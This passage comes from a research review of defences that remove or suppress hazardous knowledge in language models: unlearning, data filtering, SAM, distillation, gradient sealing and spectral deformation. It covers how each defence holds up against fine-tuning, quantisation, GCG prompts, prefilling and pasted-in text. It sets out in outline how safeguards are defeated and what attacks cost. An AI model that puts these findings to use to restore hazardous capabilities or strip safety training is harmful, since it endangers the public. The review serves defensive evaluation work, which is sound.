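Recovering facts in this test is strong evidence that they were hidden, but failing to recover them is weaker evidence that they were removed. A method might hide each fact in a separate part of the model, so that exposing some facts doesn't expose others. Deeb and Roger tried to build a difficult case by storing birthdays in the first half of the layers and then training only the second half to withhold some of them. Retraining raised accuracy on the withheld birthdays from 35% to 83%. They also broke RepNoise, a defence against fine-tuning,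 after a wide search over training settings. However, the test only works for separate facts, and a skill such as programming doesn't divide into independent pieces.

### Knowledge that returns when the model is compressed

Hidden knowledge can come back without anyone attacking the model. Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. For a block of weights whose largest absolute value is *m*, storage in *N* bits rounds each weight *w* to

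$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{m}{2^{N-1}}$$

If *m* is 200, the step Δ is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 7. In 4 bits, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. In 8 bits, they round to about 3.1 and 6.3, so most of the change survives.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that unlearning is vulnerable because it changes the weights so little. To keep the model useful, developers typically use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama-3-8B. As a result, the 4-bit copy of the unlearned model ends up close to the 4-bit copy of the original.

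The tested models were first fine-tuned on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books and then trained to forget them. Across the methods that tried to preserve usefulness, the models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. Quantisation to 8 bits changed little. With one method, the score for reproducing passages of Harry Potter word for word rose from 13.0 to 75.6 after 4-bit quantisation, not far below the 85.3 that the quantised model scored without unlearning. With another method, RMU, the score rose from 14.2 to 50.5, but the RMU model had also lost all the related knowledge it was supposed to keep, and quantisation brought much of that back too.

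Only someone with the weights can quantise a model, but that may well be the company that runs it. A hosting service that switched to a 4-bit copy to save money could accidentally restore the knowledge, and its customers could then get it by asking. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by using a higher learning rate on only the parts of the model most involved in the targeted knowledge. With one method, this cut the word-for-word score after quantisation from 66.0 to zero. But with another, it cut the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

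### Making the unlearned model harder to move

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, try to make unlearning survive small changes to the weights, using a technique called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \rho} \; \ell_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta)$$

where $\ell_f$ is low when the model has forgotten the hazardous material, $\ell_r$ is low when it has kept everything else, and λ balances the two. The inner step looks for the change δ, no longer than ρ, that does most to bring the knowledge back. Latent adversarial training has the same structure, but it disturbs activations instead of weights. For a small ρ, the worst change is approximately a single step along the gradient:

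$$\delta^* \approx \rho\, \frac{\nabla \ell_f(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla \ell_f(\theta) \rVert_2}$$

The developer takes that step, computes the gradient at the new position, and uses it to update the original weights. This takes much less compute than TAR, which simulates up to 64 steps of fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues set ρ to 0.01, and found that 0.001 gave little protection while 0.1 interfered with the unlearning.

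| WMDP-Bio accuracy of Zephyr-7B | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 26% | 26% |
| Retrained on 20 hazardous examples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| Retrained on 20 hazardous examples, three passes | 63% | 41% |
| Retrained on 60 hazardous examples, one pass | 63% | 55% |

SAM slowed relearning considerably, but sixty examples still brought back most of the knowledge. SAM helped more against adversarial prompts. Fan and colleagues attacked NPO models trained with and without SAM, using the adapted form of GCG that had broken RMU. The attack undid much of the unlearning in the plain NPO model but none in the SAM version, even though its training included no adversarial prompts. A version trained with random changes to the weights resisted the attack equally well.

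The SAM version of NPO may resist the attack better than plain NPO because its unlearning affects the opening tokens of an answer. Under attack, plain NPO's predictions for the first few tokens stayed close to the original model's, whereas the SAM version's differed from the first token. Plain NPO's unlearning was therefore shallow in the same sense as refusal training. This result is some of the best evidence that training a model to withstand changes to its weights can also protect it against prompt attacks. But it covers only one kind of prompt attack, and the main experiments include no activation edits, pruning, quantisation or jailbreaks that rewrite the question. The SAM model also scored only 42% on MMLU, slightly below plain NPO's 44% and well below the original model.

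### Copying the model without its hidden knowledge

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, instead replace the weights that hold the knowledge. They use distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate another model's outputs. They found that a student with random initial weights learned an unlearned model's wanted behaviour but not its hidden abilities. The student learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, and hidden knowledge by definition doesn't appear in them.

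When a model that already has the unwanted knowledge learns to imitate an ideal teacher, one that never encountered that material, a few steps of fine-tuning afterwards still bring the knowledge back. Imitating such a teacher is therefore not enough if the student's weights still contain the facts.

Training a student model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO) instead adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model and trains that copy to match the unlearned model's outputs. The noise damages both hidden and useful knowledge, but the training restores only what still appears in those outputs. Adding more noise should remove more of the hidden knowledge but require more retraining.

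Lee and colleagues report that UNDO also makes unlearning more robust on WMDP. In their abstract, they describe robustness to fine-tuning but don't mention jailbreak prompts, activation edits or quantisation. If distillation does not pass the knowledge to the student model, prompts should fail too, because there would be nothing to retrieve. That prediction still needs a direct test, since the student could also learn whatever the unlearned model leaks in its outputs.

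### Blocking the gradients

Gradient-Sealed Unlearning (GSU) aims to stop an attacker from teaching the model a forbidden subject, whether or not the model knew it before. The method, described in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses the gates inside each layer, which control how much of a signal passes through. Any update to a gate's weights is proportional to the slope of the gate's response at the input it receives. When that input is strongly negative, the slope is close to zero, so fine-tuning hardly changes the gate.

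The developer first fine-tunes a disposable copy on examples of the forbidden subject and notes which gates' inputs rise. Training then restarts from the original weights and pushes those inputs below a negative threshold τ, with a penalty of

$$\text{ReLU}(u - \tau)^2$$

for each input that remains above it. Other terms suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ones. In one test on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, this reduced the average slope of the selected gates by about 24% on forbidden text and 11% on ordinary text, so the seal is far from complete.

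GSU's results vary with the size of the model. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama taught private facts about invented authors, the highest extraction score an attacker could reach without ruining the model was 50.1% without GSU and 27.9% with it. On a 9-billion-parameter Qwen, the score after five passes through the attacker's data was 90.9% without GSU and 92.9% with it. The score with GSU dropped to 45.1% when the developer had trained on exactly the examples the attacker would use, but a real developer could rarely do that.

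On WMDP-Bio, GSU held accuracy to 34.1% late in the attack, but plain RMU held it to 34.8% and did slightly better on the other two measures. Łucki and colleagues raised an RMU version of the same base model to 62.4% by fine-tuning it on five examples. The attack on GSU used far more data but a learning rate fifty times lower. The two forms of fine-tuning aren't directly comparable, but a test that leaves RMU almost intact is too weak to show that a defence is robust. In the same test, NPO with SAM held accuracy to 38.5%, slightly worse than plain NPO's 36.4%.

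The main experiments test GSU only against attacks that update all the weights, not against prompts or activation edits. Blocking gradients gives no particular reason to expect protection against those two, since neither needs the gates' weights to change.

### When a failed prompt is evidence

How much a failed prompt attack tells a developer depends on how likely it was to succeed if the knowledge was still there. Call that probability *s*, and assume that no prompt can retrieve knowledge that has gone. Then

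$$\frac{P(\text{removed} \mid \text{attack failed})}{P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{attack failed})} = \frac{P(\text{removed})}{P(\text{hidden})} \times \frac{1}{1 - s}$$

Let *s* be the chance that an attack recovers knowledge that is still present. A failed attack multiplies the odds that the knowledge was removed by only 1.25 if *s* is 20%, but by 20 if *s* is 95%. Ordinary GCG against RMU belongs near the bottom of this range, because it fails even though the knowledge is present. A developer can estimate *s* by running the same attack on a model known to hide the knowledge in a similar way, such as Deeb and Roger's model with birthdays stored in its lower layers. Without such a check, thousands of failed prompts may show only that the same obstacle blocked them all.

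Failed fine-tuning can be ambiguous too, because TAR and GSU obstruct training without necessarily removing knowledge. The evidence for removal is much stronger if adapted prompts, activation edits and retraining on independent facts all fail to recover the knowledge, and the model can still learn other subjects normally.

A company that keeps its model's weights private may not need to remove the knowledge from them. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) notes that relearning attacks are harder for someone who can only send queries, particularly if the provider restricts fine-tuning or monitors use. For that company, prompts that fail to recover the knowledge are direct evidence about the attacks its users can make, even if the weights still contain it. That evidence is not enough once someone else can fine-tune, compress or download the model.

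## Does leaving knowledge out of pretraining protect against both?

Leaving specialised facts out of pretraining gives some protection against both white-box and black-box attacks. In the main study, filtered models resisted prompts designed to draw out the knowledge about as well as circuit-broken models did, and resisted fine-tuning for much longer than those models. A model that never learned a fact can't reveal it, whether the attacker rewords the question or edits the weights. But an attacker can still paste the missing text into the prompt or teach the model the subject by fine-tuning. Filtering has done much less to make models refuse harmful requests, which they can learn to answer from almost any data.

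### Filtering out hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on differently filtered versions of the same data. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a mix with more scientific papers and more questions and answers.

Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from the hazardous biology papers that accompany WMDP-Bio. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data, and the rest go to a small classifier that uses their text to determine whether to keep them. The blocklist flags 98% of the relevant documents, but in a test that included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The classifier is meant to keep the others in the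 training data. Since more than 90% of documents never reach the classifier, filtering adds less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The "strong" filter, which removes the most data, skips the classifier and discards every document the keyword blocklist flags. That was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. The "weak" filter does the same in the main phase but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it discarded 4.96%.

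The researchers also had to change the WMDP-Bio test, because choosing the longest answer to every question scores 46%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. They removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they present each answer separately, measure the probability the model assigns to it, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice.

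| Model | Multiple choice, guessable questions removed | Answers scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When the answers were scored separately, the filtered models did no better, or barely better, than guessing. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The format was not the problem, since training on almost 100,000 more multiple-choice examples raised the scores of both the filtered and unfiltered models by about two points. The filtered models may have used shortcuts that remain in the questions, or worked out some answers from the ordinary biology they learned.

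The test also favours the filter because the blocklist comes from a collection that includes the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions, so the developers knew unusually well what to leave out. A developer with a vaguer idea of which facts are dangerous would probably miss more of them.

### Filtering and circuit breaking compared

O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, with and without latent adversarial training, and to the filtered models, then attacked all of them. The few-shot attack put 16 solved questions before the real one, and the GCG attack used one optimised string for every question. They optimised the latent attack on 32 other questions. Harmless fine-tuning used Wikipedia text. Adversarial fine-tuning used the hazardous biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

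| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompts | Helps | Helps more | Best |
| GCG | Helps more, on average | Helps | Similar to the single defences |
| Latent attack | Weak on multiple choice, strong when answers are scored separately | Stronger on multiple choice if combined with latent adversarial training | Better than filtering alone |
| Harmless fine-tuning | Holds | Soon fails | Should hold, as filtering alone does |
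| Adversarial fine-tuning | Holds far longer | Soon fails | Similar to filtering, perhaps slightly better |
| Relevant text supplied in the prompt | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Supplied text and fine-tuning | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Neither defence was clearly better against prompts alone, but filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as circuit breaking. This fits the distinction between hidden and removed knowledge, because training on Wikipedia text can disturb whatever hides the biology in a circuit-broken model but can't teach a filtered model biology that the text doesn't contain.

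Oddly, the latent attack substantially raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their scores when each answer was judged separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect, but did not establish, that the attack taught the models a general trick for multiple-choice questions rather than restoring any knowledge of biology.

The evidence on prompts is also narrower than the evidence on fine-tuning. These models had no chat training, so they had no refusals for a jailbreak to overcome, and nobody tested persistent attacks such as PAIR or long conversations. Such attacks can extract less from a model that lacks the knowledge, but they could still help a filtered model make better use of any that got through the filter.

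The researchers also tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong information and added the rewritten papers to the final phase of training. This slightly slowed adversarial fine-tuning on the multiple-choice test, but it often raised the model's score in other tests. The false papers may have made the model more familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helps with guessing.

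### When the attacker supplies the text

To test how well filtered models use information they never learned, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. An expert could answer them unaided, and a non-expert could after reading the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, filtered models did well, but circuit-broken models still answered badly.

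Tampering was the more dangerous attack on most of the defences in earlier sections, but getting around filtering doesn't require access to the weights. Anyone with a chat window can paste in a passage containing the missing knowledge. Adding circuit breaking blocks this attack by people who can only send prompts. Someone with the weights can still disable the circuit breaker by fine-tuning and then paste in the passage, and this combination defeated every model in the study.

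O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the passage can also read it, so the model may add little. The danger is greater if the model can search for sources itself, or can explain and combine passages that the attacker wouldn't understand. A company that keeps its weights private could use the same property to its advantage by connecting the filtered model to a specialist database for vetted researchers and leaving it disconnected for everyone else.

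### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. An attacker who can run a hundred steps already has the hardware and code to run thousands more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one such run at about $50. They treat 305 million tokens as enough to restore the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted that amount. The $50 is therefore best read as the cost of the attack they tested, and full recovery may cost a different amount.

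If computing is this cheap, the obstacle must be the training data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and infer that good attack data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. I find this estimate weak for the biology they tested. That money also paid for writing the test questions and for subjects other than biology, while the biology papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical and biological research. The argument is stronger for information that is secret or scattered. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how the effort of collecting such data relates to the success of an attack.

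Maiwald and colleagues studied a case in which the data left out of pretraining are easy to get. Protein language models train on sequences of amino acids much as chatbots train on text, and scientists use them to predict how proteins behave. Developers usually release the weights, and some already filter the training data. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins.

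As intended, the filter lowered the correlation between the predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins at 3 billion parameters, and hardly changed it for other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, because unfiltered models improved faster. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Most of the sequences are in public databases, so getting the data would not slow an attacker down.

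Fine-tuning on harmless data also restored some of the lost ability. After training only on measurements of non-viral proteins, the largest filtered model made up 63% of its original deficit in predicting mutations in viral proteins, but only 33% on a second set of tests. An unfiltered model given the same training also improved and stayed ahead. In *Deep Ignorance*, harmless fine-tuning recovered nothing, but the training data were encyclopaedia articles rather than data from a neighbouring subject. A filter may protect less well if the attacker trains on the permitted material closest to what the filter removed.

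### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering looks much less effective when the aim is to change how a model behaves. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), one of which had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and gave them 250 harmful requests. Circuit breaking worked on these models, but filtering made the model only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples and considerably more vulnerable to few-shot prompts.

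Two studies of toxic language suggest that a model may need some exposure to harmful language before a developer can train it to avoid that language. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing the most toxic 9% of a training collection cut toxic output by about 18%, but also made the model slightly worse at recognising toxicity. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models trained on more toxic text represent toxicity more distinctly. These models produce more toxic language at first, but later training removes it more easily, at least until the share of toxic text gets too high.

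O'Brien and colleagues propose that this applies to propensities, such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests, but not to precise knowledge. A model can learn a propensity from many kinds of text because it doesn't depend on particular facts. Detailed knowledge of a virus comes from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove. This explanation fits the results but remains a hypothesis, because the two sets of experiments also used different models, filters and attacks.

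Even when the aim is to keep knowledge out of a model, removing harmful documents may not be enough if the model can work out the same answers from harmless ones. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in an artificial world of drugs and effects. A statement that drug B causes heart failure counts as an ordinary warning, but giving the same fact in reverse, by naming drug B to someone who wants to cause heart failure, counts as harmful.

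The researchers trained small models on different versions of this world, taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then attacked them:

| Training data | Prefilling succeeds | Harmless fine-tuning breaks refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful answers rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All mentions of dangerous effects removed | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |

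The broadest filter stopped both attacks, but it also cut accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%, because the model no longer knew the drugs' side effects. The relationships in this world are much simpler than those in real science, but the result still shows that filtering removes a piece of knowledge only if it also removes everything the model could easily infer it from.

Models can still learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of their pretraining data, but in one study this depended on how the data was filtered. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) took models that had trained on little medical text and taught them to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. Models trained with only the medical words removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing notably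 more ordinary ones. When whole medical documents were removed instead, the models refused both kinds almost equally often. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can refuse an unfamiliar subject just by detecting that it is unfamiliar. Recognising toxicity is harder, because toxic text uses familiar words in a harmful way.

### Removing words, or confining what they teach

Document filters throw away a lot of harmless text and can still miss a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless page. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford therefore trained a classifier to label individual tokens. They either left the medical tokens in the text but didn't train the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder, which worked better.

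The researchers measure the effect as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model trained with compute *C* predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with compute *C*′, the slowdown is *C*/*C*′. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. Both figures grew with model size.

They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until each predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. The model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one that had unlearned medicine through RMU. The model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage over unlearning than *Deep Ignorance* found for a similar filter.

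Because labelling data is expensive and never perfect, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the unwanted text in the training data and controlling where the model stores what it learns. Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) reserves some of the weights in each layer for the unwanted subject, in this case biology. When the model trains on text labelled as biology, only the reserved weights change. When it trains on text labelled as harmless, SGTM switches those weights off, so the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can change all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

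Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from text that the labels missed. In one experiment, a model learned English and Spanish stories, and Spanish was the unwanted subject. The labels missed 144 million tokens of Spanish. After the researchers deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was

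$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

With an ordinary filter it would have been 100%, since the model would have learned from every token the filter missed.

Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model had to be fine-tuned on 92 million tokens of biology before its predictions were as good as the unfiltered model's. A model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science also needed 92 million tokens, while one whose training left out only biology articles needed 85 million. A model treated with RMU needed 13 million. Removing biology this way took 5 to 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

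Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. A developer could then give a trusted customer the module they need without training another model. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, the results were close to those of data filtering, and the missing abilities were harder to restore by fine-tuning than they were after ordinary unlearning.

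### Training against the subject from the start

Filtering leaves the model to learn whatever it can from the remaining text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use some of the removed documents to push the model in the opposite direction. They rank the training documents by medical content and leave out those that make up the top 20% of tokens. Every 50 steps of ordinary training, they take one step on documents from the top 5% that makes the model worse at predicting them. In its simplest form, that step is

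$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell_F(\theta)$$

where $\ell_F$ is the model's prediction error on the medical text, η is the current learning rate and *c* sets the strength of the suppression. Ordinary training would have a minus sign. Applied to a finished model, this kind of step tends to damage everything else too. During pretraining, the ordinary steps in between can repair that damage.

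Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers until it matched an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting new papers. These are the results at 1 billion parameters. The loss columns show how much worse each model was than the unfiltered one before the attack.

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Added loss on general text | Added loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
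| Document filtering | 0.10 million | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | +0.01 | +0.59 |

An attacker needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo DETER as to undo filtering alone, up from 3 times at 113 million parameters. But the attack still used only 2.09 million tokens, 0.01% of the model's original training data. DETER also did less harm than token filtering or RMU to biology, the most closely related subject the model was meant to keep.

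A side experiment shows that a model's ignorance before an attack can reveal little about its resistance. Training methods usually keep running averages of past gradients. When a small model's ordinary and suppression training steps shared these averages, its error on medical papers rose by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when the two kinds of step had separate averages. Yet both versions needed almost the same amount of fine-tuning to recover, because nearly all of the extra error disappeared in the first few fine-tuning steps.

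### Why 0.10 million and 300 million don't conflict

O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 300 million tokens and Glarou and Jaggi's figure of 0.10 million measure different things, so they don't show that the smaller amount of training undid filtering where the larger amount had failed. O'Brien and colleagues chose the size of their attack in advance, then tested how well the model answered specialised questions. Glarou and Jaggi's figure is how many tokens their model needed to match a target for predicting the next word in medical papers.

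That target is much easier to reach. A novel is roughly 0.10 million tokens long, and nobody could learn medicine from one novel's worth of papers. But a model can learn the layout, phrasing and common terms of medical papers, which makes the next word easier to predict. The unfiltered model also set a low standard, because it had trained on educational web pages and not on a collection of PubMed papers. On medical exam questions, the DETER model still scored below the filtered model after an attack of about 16 million tokens, long after both had met the target for predicting papers.

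The Wikipedia experiment supports this reading. Shilov and colleagues also measured prediction error there, but a filtered model needed 85 to 92 million tokens to catch up with the unfiltered one. The unfiltered model had trained on the kind of text used in the test, including roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so the filtered model had far more to learn. Token counts are therefore useful for comparing defences within one study, where the target and the attack are the same, but they are a poor guide to how long a filter would protect a released model.

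### Which of these methods have faced prompts?

Most of the newer studies ask whether the knowledge comes back under fine-tuning. Few of them try to draw it out with prompts.

| Study | Tampering | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Latent attacks and fine-tuning | Few-shot, GCG and supplied text |
| Rathi and Radford | Fine-tuning | Ordinary questions |
| Shilov and colleagues | Fine-tuning | None |
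| Maiwald and colleagues | Fine-tuning | None |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Fine-tuning | Ordinary test questions |
| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Prefilling and GCG |

The omission is most excusable for plain filtering, because a prompt can't retrieve knowledge the model doesn't have. But giving the model text that contains the missing knowledge should work against every method that only removes knowledge. Shilov and colleagues expect it to work against SGTM, and Maiwald and colleagues mention it as a possible attack on protein models that would take fewer resources.

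The missing test matters more for DETER, because its suppression steps might prevent the model from learning medicine or might partly hide what it learns from the remaining documents. Slow recovery under fine-tuning is consistent with either. If some of the knowledge is hidden, a well-chosen prompt might recover it without any training, as the adapted GCG prefix did with RMU.

Li and colleagues did test both kinds of attack on a pretraining defence, although theirs targets the model's behaviour rather than its knowledge. They insert a label, "safe" or "unsafe", after each passage of the pretraining text, and end the document after an unsafe passage. The model learns to judge its own output as it writes and to stop when the output becomes harmful. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way resisted prefilling and GCG better than both an ordinary chat model and the filtered model from *Safety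 Pretraining*.

It also resisted fine-tuning through a company's service. After training on harmful examples, it complied with 7% of harmful requests, while the other two models complied with more than 75%. But this result relied on the company mixing a few safety examples into the customer's data and prompting the model to begin each answer with a verdict. Someone who downloads the weights can skip both steps. Without those steps, compliance rose to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning.

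## How far does the answer depend on the attacker's resources and on how the model is released?

The answer depends heavily on both. Most weight-level defences make attacks take more effort but don't make them impossible, so it helps to ask how much harm an attacker can do with a given amount of effort. A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit that effort by capping queries, banning accounts and screening answers. Someone with a copy of the weights can keep training it for as long as their resources allow, and the developer won't see it happen.

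### What an answer costs

Suppose an attacker with a copy of the weights wants *n* harmful answers. Each prompt costs *q* to run and succeeds with probability *p*, so prompting alone costs about *nq*/*p*. The attacker could instead pay *F* once to fine-tune the defence away, after which every prompt works. The cheaper option costs

$$C(n) = \min\left(\frac{nq}{p},\; F + nq\right)$$

In an invented example, an attack prompt costs one cent and succeeds 2% of the time on both model A and model B, but removing the defence costs $5 on A and $5,000 on B.

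| Harmful answers wanted | Cheapest attack on A | Cheapest attack on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 (prompting) | $0.50 (prompting) |
| 1,000 | $15 (fine-tuning) | $500 (prompting) |
| 100,000 | $1,005 (fine-tuning) | $6,000 (fine-tuning) |

An evaluator who tried only prompts would rate the two models equally safe. B's extra resistance to fine-tuning doesn't raise the cost for an attacker who wants a single answer, because prompting is already cheaper than fine-tuning. For an attacker who wants 1,000 answers, it multiplies the cost by 33. An attacker who wants an AI agent to carry out a long task is closer to the one who wants 1,000 answers, since one refusal can stop the whole task.

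If the company bans chat users after ten attempts, a user's chance of getting at least one answer is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, on either model. The user can open more accounts, but each takes time, and the company may notice the pattern.

### Erosion under longer training

*A Few Steps Further* traces how harm grows with the attacker's effort against real defences. It surveys fifteen methods and finds that each protects against a limited attacker. Some methods train the model to withstand small disturbances, some train it against a short simulated attack, as TAR does, and some make harmful training also reduce the model's abilities, as SEAM does. Fine-tuning moves the weights away from their released values, and nothing keeps the protection in place once they have moved far enough.

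The researchers tested six of the fifteen defences on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes (3,375 steps) at each of three learning rates. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 and accuracy on four general tests.

Harmfulness was higher at the end of training than at release in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. An increase does not show much erosion by itself, since the smallest was only 0.022, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same part of training as in the undefended model.

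Other runs at the highest learning rate show how much the outcome varied:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3-8B | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr-7B | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine even improved the model's general ability. With CTRAP, which trains a model to collapse after harmful fine-tuning, the attacked model lost some ability but far from all of it. VAA disturbs the weights during safety training and concentrates on the examples the model handles worst. It was the only defence to keep harmfulness low on any model throughout the attack, but the defended Zephyr was already much less capable than the undefended one, which scored 0.664.

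These results support treating most such defences as ways to delay an attacker, though the study has gaps. Each setting had one run, the attacker reused the same examples instead of collecting more, and the six defences tested did not include TAR, SEAM or RepNoise. The attacker also made only three passes through the data, so VAA might still fail on Zephyr under a longer attack.

### Slowing down all training

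In *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (2025), Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues proposed making any fine-tuning of a released model impractically slow. Their method relies on the need for training to take smaller steps where the error curves more sharply, to avoid overshooting.

Suppose one layer multiplies its input by 3. The developer replaces it with a layer that multiplies by 3,000, followed by one that multiplies by 0.001. The output stays the same, but adding 0.001 to the second number now doubles the output, whereas adding 0.001 to the original 3 would have changed it by only 0.03%. An attacker therefore has to train in tiny steps to avoid wrecking the model, and many language models stop learning when the steps get too small.

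For an error surface shaped like a smooth bowl, the best method that uses only gradients needs about

$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

steps to guarantee an error within ε of the minimum. Here *L* is a limit on how sharply the surface curves, θ₀ is the starting point and θ\* is the minimum. Increasing *L* a hundredfold therefore multiplies the number of steps by about ten.

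Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, show how a developer can raise that curvature by changing the weights. A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches its input in different directions. If σ₁ is the largest singular value and *H* is the matrix of the error's curvatures, then for a suitable weight matrix *W*

$$\sigma_1(H) \ge c\,\sigma_1(W)$$

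The factor *c* depends on the surrounding layers and on how well their directions line up with those of *W*. If *c* is close to zero, the bound guarantees very little. The method, SpecDef, multiplies the 25 largest singular values in a few layers by a large number α and inserts layers that cancel the effect on the output.

The researchers compared SpecDef with earlier defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They counted how many steps of fine-tuning it took to reach 60% on WMDP-Bio:

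| Model | Learning rate 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93 | 30 | 20 |
| RMU | Not reached in 510 | 40 | 30 |
| NPO with SAM | Not reached in 510 | 73 | 43 |
| TAR | Not reached in 510 | 126 | 66 |
| SpecDef, α = 10,000 | Model breaks down | Model breaks down | Model breaks down |

TAR appeared to resist attack almost completely at the lowest learning rate, where its score was still 30.7% after 510 steps, but it failed quickly when the rate was five times higher. An attacker's effort therefore includes trying different settings as well as training for longer. With SpecDef, the model's predictions deteriorated badly within ten steps at every rate.

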